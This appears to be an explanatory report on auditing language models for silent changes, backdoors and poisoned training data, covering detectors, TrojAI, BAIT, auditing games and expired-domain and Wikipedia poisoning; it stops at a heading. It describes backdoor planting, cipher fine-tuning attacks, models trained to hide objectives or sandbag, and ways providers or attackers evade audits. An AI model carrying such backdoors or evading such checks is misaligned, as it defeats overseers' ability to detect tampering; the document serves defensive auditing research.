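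Later, the auditor collects three fresh replies to each prompt. The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two sets of replies, would cause frequent false alarms. Even if the model has not changed, the three fresh replies to a prompt all agree 25% of the time, and each such agreement would trigger an alarm. With five prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The researchers prove that no rule can eliminate both false alarms and missed changes with three fresh replies to one prompt. When a two-way tie may have collapsed to one token, the two error rates add up to at least 1/16.

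The auditor therefore averages the total variation distance over several prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's share of the reference replies and its share of the fresh ones. If the reference replies are split evenly between two tokens, three identical fresh replies give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. After a change that breaks all five ties, the average is 0.5. An unchanged model would produce that average only if each of the five prompts gave three identical replies by chance, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.43 allows for one tie surviving the change but raises the false alarm rate to about 1.6%. These figures assume even ties and independent replies, but requests that arrive together may share a server load and agree more often.

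Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. Border inputs tended to carry over between providers of the same model but rarely between different models, so the auditor has to search again for each model. The method failed on two endpoints because the model's first token was part of reasoning that the provider hides.

### Testing the tests with deliberate changes

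A detector's success in an experiment depends on how large a change the experimenters make. To compare detectors on small changes, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies get ordinary fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others get LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small adapter. The rest have some weights set to zero (pruning) or random noise added to every weight. The fine-tuning conversations came from real users of GPT-4 and resembled what the models already wrote, which made the changes harder to detect.

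The researchers applied these changes to five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights and gave each detector ten replies per prompt from each version. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered copy produces a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Method | What the auditor sees | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
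|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Text | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

The costs are based on the price the researchers used for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and one reply to each prompt every hour. At that rate, collecting the replies for each side of a comparison takes ten hours. At least one monitoring project, DailyBench, has stopped because of cost. It ran a benchmark on five models four times a day for 40 days, at $5 a day.

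The confidence intervals for benchmark accuracy and log probability tracking overlap, so their overall scores do not clearly show which is better. The difference is clearer for small changes. In the pruning tests, model equality testing reached an AUC of at least 0.9 only when half the weights were removed. Benchmark accuracy reached that level with one weight in 16 removed, and log probability tracking with one in 1,024, the smallest amount tested. Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

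Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on a different set of nine models, with a wider range of changes, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. With five prompts and three fresh replies to each, it had an AUC of 0.9. Collecting those fifteen replies every hour costs $2.20 a year. At that price, the best other text-only method, a version of model equality testing at a temperature of zero, reached 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC for a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Log probability tracking still did slightly better overall. Spreading requests over more prompts also helped, as five prompts with ten replies each outperformed one prompt with fifty.

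All the methods in the first study had trouble with LoRA. The adapter can change a layer's weights only in a small number of independent directions, eight in these tests. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit. If the full update has strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on in its independent directions, from largest to smallest, the closest update with only k directions has a size of:

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)

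This is never larger than the full update, because it leaves out the remaining terms. On a model with 0.5 billion weights, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. But Chauvin and colleagues used the same very low learning rate for both, and developers usually choose a higher one for LoRA, so real LoRA fine-tuning is probably easier to detect than these results suggest. The retailer still cannot count on noticing a short run.

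These tests might help with backdoors, which ordinary questions rarely reveal. An attacker who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning also shifts weights that affect the model's response to "x", so an auditor might detect the change without finding the trigger. TinyChange includes no backdoors, so this is an inference.

The benchmark is also easier for detectors than a commercial service would be. The researchers mixed in simulated traffic to reproduce the effect of varying batches, but they did not treat new chips or new serving software as harmless changes that a detector should ignore. A detector sensitive enough to detect one training step will probably flag those too. An AUC also combines results at every threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms for hourly use. An auditor who checks every hour needs the sequential methods described earlier as well as a sensitive measurement.

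A test that sends only "x" can also miss changes outside the weights. If somebody edits the help page that the assistant fetches for warranty questions, the model's reply to "x" will probably stay the same. The retailer could run a one-token test every hour to look for changes to the model and its regression suite every month to check the answers customers see.

### Comparing a host with a trusted copy

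The retailer has its own copy of the weights, so it can compare the host's answers with answers it generates itself. A reference collected from the host in May would be useless if the host had been running the wrong model all along.

The most obvious checks work badly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that models asked to identify themselves often gave the right family name but rarely the right size or precision, and a system prompt could usually make them give another identity. The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise models by their writing. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart, but these classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, at distinguishing a model from its quantised copy.

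Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare each of the host's answers with many local answers to the same prompt. The auditor gives each answer a score based on how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its tokens come. The rank of the host's answer among m local answers is:

r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m

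U is a random number between 0 and 1, which breaks ties. If the host's answer scores higher than 90 of 100 local answers and ties with none, r is 0.9. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so 200 prompts should produce about 20 ranks in each tenth of the range. If 60 fall in the top tenth, the host is writing too many answers that the local model would find unlikely. The auditor sorts the n ranks and measures how far they are from evenly spaced with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

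ω² = 1 / (12n) + sum of ((2i − 1) / (2n) − rᵢ)² over the sorted ranks

The test needs only one request to the host per prompt, and the prompts can be ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues report that, for the same number of requests, the test detected changes better than model equality testing in every setting they tried. These included quantisation, fine-tuning, a hidden system prompt that weakened the model's safeguards, and replacement with another model.

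However, the local copy has to use the same settings as the host. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that honest hosts choose their own temperatures and default system prompts and may penalise repeated words, often without documenting these settings. An auditor who tests against a single configuration may therefore accuse an honest host. Mei and colleagues work for TokenRhythm Technologies, and *API-TAIL* evaluates the company's own method.

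Their test is designed to catch a host that secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Different settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look strange. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Run each answer through the local copy and find each token's surprisal, which is its log probability with the sign reversed. Unlikely tokens have a high surprisal.
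2. Calculate how much more surprising the whole answer is than the local model would expect: z = (sum of surprisals − expected sum) / (standard deviation of the sum).
3. Find the temperature at which the z values of all the answers add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift caused by the host's settings.
4. Count the answers whose z is still above 3, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

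To decide how many strange-looking answers an audit should allow, the researchers generated answers under 16 to 19 honest configurations. For each configuration, they found the limit that it would exceed in only 5% of audits, and they used the highest of these limits. In one test with short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200. If the host replaced 10% of the answers, about 20 would come from the substitute, and at least 8 answers in the batch would have to look strange to raise an alarm.

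The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest and ordinary. With 200 requests and 10% of answers replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one case, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform with default settings, and the test raised an alarm only 7% of the time even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

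The test's accuracy depends heavily on its list of honest configurations. When the researchers left out word penalties, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. But each addition to the list can raise the limit and make real substitution harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues applied the same strict calibration to the rank test and model equality testing, neither detected 10% substitution at all. However, they had adapted both methods, and their main comparison gave model equality testing only two answers per prompt from each side. Model equality testing also failed in a separate check with ten answers per prompt. Independent researchers have yet to repeat the comparison.

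The retailer also has to decide what it considers honest. Mei and colleagues included a default system prompt on their list of what counts as honest, but the retailer wants to catch a hidden instruction to sell warranties. Their test still flagged one host that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Because the retailer agreed its settings with the host, it can use a much shorter list and a lower limit.

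### Providers who recognise the test

All these methods depend on the provider treating test prompts like any others. A provider that recognises them can answer them with the genuine model and use the altered one for everyone else. Known benchmark questions are easy to recognise, as is an hourly prompt of "x" that requests one token. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that failed to announce an update, but this deters only providers who expect to be caught. Providers can also block a test unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests there impossible.

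Rotating and held-back questions make a test suite harder to recognise, especially if they look like real customers' questions. If the retailer logged the full prompts and any documents the assistant fetched, it could also use its local copy to score answers that customers have already received, so the host would have no special queries to recognise. The host could still replace a small share of answers at random. In Mei and colleagues' test with short Qwen answers, cutting the share of replaced answers from 10% to 5% lowered the detection rate from 33% to 9%.

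## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour in models

A regression suite detects only the behaviour that its questions bring out, so an attacker can damage a model without changing its scores. Alber and colleagues demonstrated this with medical misinformation in a *Nature Medicine* study of January 2025. They used The Pile, a large collection of text often used for training. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them, and replaced some of the genuine text with it. They then compared models trained on the altered data with clean ones.

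At the lowest dose, misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the resulting model's answers contained incorrect information, a figure that is hard to interpret without the rate for a clean model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a peer-reviewed article, reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8%. Yet the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. The researchers estimated that an attacker could use 40,000 articles to do the same to a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, for less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, which was not true of the simple backdoors that took only 250 documents.

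An average score can hide damage of this kind. Suppose 2 of the retailer's 200 fixed questions are about warranties, and the assistant's accuracy on those two falls from 90% to 50%. Its overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the ordinary variation between months. A model can pick the right answer from a list and still make a false claim when it writes a paragraph of advice. The score may not change at all if the planted behaviour appears only in response to a trigger.

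An attacker with access to the weights can get a similar result without poisoning any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers altered 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false medical facts. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. An auditor with the original file could detect this attack immediately by comparing hashes.

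Alber and colleagues caught much of the harmful output by checking its facts against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations between things, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the graph supports what the answer claims about them. NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work, reports that the software caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation and works with any model. About 81% of the passages it flagged were harmful, a share that would fall if harmful passages were rarer than in the test. The retailer could check its assistant's promises against its product database in the same way. This would catch a false claim about warranties, whatever its cause, but not an unwanted sales pitch that was true.

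### Sleeper Agents and the TrojAI programme

Safety training before release may not remove a hidden backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. Sometimes adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the developers' tests but still appeared when somebody used the real trigger. An auditor who sees a bad behaviour vanish between two versions therefore can't conclude that anyone has repaired the model.

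The largest effort to detect backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Its organisers trained large numbers of models, planted backdoors in some (half, in one set of 288 street-sign classifiers), and gave part of the collection to research teams. The teams wrote software to estimate the probability that a model had a backdoor, and the organisers ran it on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 rounds of this competition.

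The teams took two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model on any input. It is fast and works well on small models if the auditor has similar clean and backdoored models to learn from, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach. The table gives the best AUC they list for trigger inversion in some rounds.

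| Round | Type of model | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 |
| February 2024 | Network security | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

These are the best results, and other teams often did much worse. In the image round of February 2021, three teams using this approach scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93.

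The scores also came from detectors that the teams had tuned for each round. The organisers ran the detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. Several that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others, although the task was the same. One group's detectors did become more general with each round. Moving from images to language took substantial extra work. All the models in these comparisons came from the programme itself, so even the better transfer results don't cover models altered by a real attacker.

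Reese and colleagues also conclude that nobody can yet reliably remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. If the retailer finds a backdoor, it should restore a reference version from before the attack instead of trying to clean the current model.

### Searching for triggers

In trigger inversion for images, a scanner chooses a suspicious outcome, such as classifying every picture as a stop sign. It adds a small random patch to some ordinary pictures, measures how far the patch pushes the model towards that outcome, and repeatedly adjusts the patch to strengthen the effect. If a small patch ends up working on nearly every picture, the model probably has a backdoor. The search can be very slow because it has to cover many possible outcomes. In one TrojAI round, teams had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours.

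Text is harder to search because software cannot change a word slightly, as it can the colour of a pixel. The winner of the language-model round, a method called BAIT, gets round this by looking for the planted response instead of the trigger. Training a backdoor ties each word of the response tightly to the next, so once the first word is in place the rest tend to follow even without the trigger. BAIT works as follows:

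1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and put the same token at the start of the model's answer to each of them.
2. Find the token that the model considers most likely to come next, averaged over all the prompts, and add it to the answers.
3. Continue in this way, recording how probable each added token was.
4. Repeat the process with every other token in the vocabulary as the starting point.
5. Report a backdoor if some sequence stays highly probable from beginning to end, whatever the prompt.

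BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, and report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods. In the competition, BAIT scored a perfect 1.00, and it did so again on a second set of models without adjustment.

Suppose the retailer's refund backdoor always makes the assistant reply, "Your refund is approved and will arrive within two days." BAIT might find this sentence without finding the order number that triggers it. BAIT would have much less fixed text to find if the assistant worded the approval differently each time. It might also flag harmless text that the retailer had trained the assistant to repeat exactly, such as the store's opening hours.

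*Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026, relies on models memorising some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the auditor has the suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that some of it will reproduce poisoned training examples. The scanner treats strings that recur in this text as candidate triggers and ranks them by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. The auditor does not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance, or to retrain anything. In a test on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

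The first step can fail if the model rarely produces anything like its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step alone on a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. At that rate, 50,000 texts would presumably include about a hundred related ones, so more computation might help. But a search for recurring strings is poorly suited to this trigger, which is a manner of speaking and not a fixed phrase.

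Auditors may be able to find a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A careful attacker can make the search harder by training the model not to respond to approximate versions of the trigger, and Microsoft's scanner may then miss the backdoor.

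Finding a working trigger does not prove that somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. The auditor can try the same trigger on the reference version to learn whether the weakness is new.

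### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple detector that uses these numbers to recognise when a particular behaviour is about to appear. To build one, the auditor collects activations from some prompts that set off the behaviour and some that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activations with the behaviour) − (average activations without it)

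For a new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is a · v, the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. A high score means the activations resemble those that came before the bad behaviour. The auditor chooses the threshold for the alarm.

TrojAI's evaluators trained probes to detect backdoors in 40 language models. A probe could have scored well by recognising only the last word of the trigger, so in one version they also added that word to the clean prompts. For each backdoor, they used the probe from the best-performing layer. These probes had an average AUC of 0.935, and the AUC was above 0.993 for half the backdoors. In most models, the probes reached roughly their full accuracy after the fourth layer, well before the model produced an answer.

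The evaluators built the probes using triggers they already knew, which an auditor usually doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes for sleeper-agent models that avoid this problem. They were built from pairs of generic contrasting texts that contained no triggers, and they detected with an AUC above 0.99 that a model was about to misbehave. The paper cautions that the same signal may not exist in another family of models, or in a model that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

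A probe can detect a backdoor only while the model is processing the trigger. It can't find a dormant one, so it suits monitoring live traffic better than a monthly audit. The host may not let the retailer see activations, but the retailer could run logged conversations through its own copy of the weights. Because triggers are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones.

A successful probe also does not show how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (Inria, 2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into separate features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the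 change of language, and activating some features produced it without the trigger. To show what caused a bad answer, an investigator therefore has to intervene in the model and see whether the behaviour stops.

### Describing what changed between two versions

The methods described so far examine one model at a time. An auditor with a reference version can use model diffing, which describes how the two versions differ. The simplest form uses only their answers. The auditor gives both versions many prompts, asks another language model to suggest systematic differences between the answers, and checks each suggestion on new prompts, since some will be due to chance.

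With access to both sets of weights, the auditor can compare activations too:

1. Run the same text through both versions and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the reference version's activations from the present version's, and average the result over many texts.
3. Translate this average difference into words, for example by finding the tokens that it makes more likely.
4. Form a hypothesis about the change and test it by questioning both versions.

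If the retailer did this with the May and June versions of its assistant, the average difference might make words such as "warranty" and "cover" more likely, even on text about sofas. That would give the retailer a reason to ask the assistant about warranties, a topic missing from its regression suite.

Minder and colleagues compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). According to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent that could make this comparison identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. However, auditors may not always need access to a model's internals. The title of a 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model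 Diffing*, suggests that simpler methods can do about as well as elaborate ones.

Like every comparison with a reference version, diffing misses a backdoor that was already in the reference.

### Blind trials of auditors

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective, but four attempts on one model are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, so the game could not measure false alarms. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors with black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed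 on tests.

Human auditors are expensive, and they can do each investigation only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents, which can repeat the same investigation many times. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests an agent on a problem close to the retailer's, in which a provider wants to know whether a customer has used its fine-tuning service to make a model harmful. The agent has access to the original model, the fine-tuned model and the dataset, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

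The researchers used eight attacks from earlier work and five harmless fine-tunes, all made from OpenAI's GPT models through the company's own service. One attack taught the model a cipher, so that it refused harmful requests in plain English but answered them in cipher. Another hid harmful data among harmless examples, at 1% of the total, and a third attack used a backdoor. Ordinary content filters passed all eight datasets. The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, for over 1,400 audits in total. The table shows how often it caught the attacks at a risk threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate.

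| What the agent could do | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard safety benchmark | 19.4% |
| Read the fine-tuning examples | 23.1% |
| Read the examples, question both models and run a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| Use all the tools, including automatic summaries of the dataset and a programming tool | 56.2% |

Access to the training data helped the agent most, because the agent could use it to work out what to ask. With the cipher, for instance, the agent read a few examples, worked out the code, and sent the same harmful request in code to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave harmful instructions, also in code. Summaries of the data helped the agent find the harmful examples among the harmless ones. The agent did worst on subliminal learning, where the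 training data was only numbers.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the agent carried out only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes with each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate means one audit. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with all the tools available fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Removing only the programming tool lowered detection at the 1% rate to 4.2%, but at a 5% rate removing it made almost no difference. A few high scores for harmless models can therefore change the results greatly. Combining audits may help. A second agent that reviewed ten audits and gave a final score detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same two tools (for reading the data and questioning the models).

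Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. One harmless dataset taught the model Kashmiri, and afterwards it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The agent was right that the fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards, but nobody had attacked the model. Egler and colleagues counted such false alarms as errors because they wanted to detect malicious customers. An auditor who only wanted to know whether the model had become less safe would have counted at least some of them as successes.

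AuditBench is a larger test that gives the auditor less information. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models in total. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the planted behaviour at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

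| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

The last three tools used another model to write many varied prompts. Without that help, they were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Having the model under investigation write the user's messages worked particularly well for finding the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. That model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training data, and the agent then made the same claim itself. With this method, the agent found the favouritism in 29 of 32 investigations of two of the models. Ordinary chat rarely found it, and none of the tools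 that examined activations helped.

Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. On the easiest models, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that the researchers had trained hardest not to confess, these tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Some gave the agent more noise than it could handle. The attempt to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, so the result does not show that access to the weights has little value.

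AuditBench cannot provide a false alarm rate for clean models, because all 56 of its models had a planted behaviour and the agent knew to look for one. The agent also had neither the training data nor the original model to compare with. The trial by Egler and colleagues is the better guide for an auditor who has a reference version.

### Whether planted behaviour resembles real tampering

Researchers planted the behaviour in all these trials, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it too easy to find. Their models learned a single behaviour from a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that arises gradually from varied training might not leave such a clear trace.

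This objection is strongest for faults that nobody intended. Tampering is deliberate, and someone who wants an assistant to sell warranties might well fine-tune it on a narrow set of conversations about warranties, much as the researchers did. Poisoning pre-training data is less like these experiments, because the harmful examples are a tiny part of varied text.

Researchers also tend to select attacks that work. Egler and colleagues confirmed that each attack worked before including it. For the language-model round in which BAIT got its perfect score, TrojAI admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, each with a fixed trigger and response. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker may accept a much lower success rate. If thousands of customers will use the trigger, a backdoor that works one time in five still does a lot of damage. Such a backdoor may also need fewer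 poisoned examples and show weaker signs of its presence.

There is some direct evidence that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily auditors find it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on descriptions of the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing it, compared with 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training. Having the model continue raw text worked in over 80% of investigations of the models trained on descriptions, which suggests that this tool was partly recovering the training documents. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group of models.

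The TrojAI probes showed a similar effect. Their average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. Within each group, how reliably a backdoor worked was a much weaker predictor of how well the probes detected it. An attacker could therefore make a backdoor harder to detect by slightly changing the training examples, without necessarily making it less reliable.

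Attackers can also adapt to a particular auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent with misleading training examples and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker could succeed, for example by hiding the harmful content in a code the agent cannot read. The agent only needs to understand the data well enough to ask the right question. However, the researchers have released the agent publicly, so an attacker can test new datasets against a copy until one gets a low score.

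## What audits of very large datasets have found

Auditors of real web datasets have found huge numbers of changed files and some very harmful content, but they have seldom had evidence that anyone made the changes or added the content to influence a model. Unlike the researchers in the experiments described so far, they don't know what, if anything, was planted, so they can't count how much of it a detector missed.

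### Links that anyone can take over

Many image datasets contain only a web address and a caption for each image. Their publishers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so users download them from the original websites, perhaps years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an attacker could buy expired domains listed in these datasets and replace the images.

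The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and called a domain expired if all four lookups failed to find it. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% |
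| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% |

Older lists generally contained more expired domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, far more than an attacker seems to need. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images whose captions suited the attack, because an attacker cannot edit the captions. They then trained an image-recognition model on the altered copy, and it misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of attempts. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen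 picture as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled for that dataset and those addresses made up at least half of its requests to their domains. They report more than 800 such downloads in six months.

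The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out the attack by searching for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images, or 45%, no longer closely matched the originals by August 2022. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing that appeared malicious. In Conceptual Captions 3M, one domain met both conditions. A speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement.

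This search easily showed that images had changed but found no evidence of tampering. It was also far from complete. At five seconds per image, one person working full time would need well over a century to look at all 183 million. Searching for the pattern would also miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

### Why hashes did not settle the matter

A dataset's publisher can prevent such substitutions by listing a hash of each image beside its address, so that users can discard any image that no longer matches. However, users will also discard images that have changed for harmless reasons. Websites often resize images or save them in a new format, and either change produces a different hash. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Strict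 checking would therefore have discarded 62% of the images still available.

Checking images with a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them. However, an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. Two old face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset verified the hashes.

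After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the download tool that appeared to account for 77% of the traffic to their domains. But three large datasets that other groups published after the warning, including RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

Hashes cannot solve the problem for Wikipedia, whose articles are supposed to change between snapshots. The attack in which someone edits a page just before a snapshot depends on predicting when the snapshot will reach that page. Wikipedia copies its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can use the previous timetable:

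predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's previous copy − start of the previous snapshot)

Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict when a Wikipedia article would be copied into a snapshot to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for the other languages studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. An attacker would be unlikely to reach these totals because Wikipedia limits and bans suspicious editors, but poisoning a few chosen articles would be much easier. The researchers suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted moderators made in that time. They estimated that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared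 with 50% for a five-minute delay.

Attackers may also be able to poison training data by posting in comment sections, without buying a domain or predicting a timetable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* sampled 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found comments on 3.4% of them, though some of these sections will have been closed or moderated. It also found that automatically placed advertisements were not a workable way to insert poison, and that only some types of poison survived when developers had a model rewrite the text before training.

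### The audit of LAION-5B

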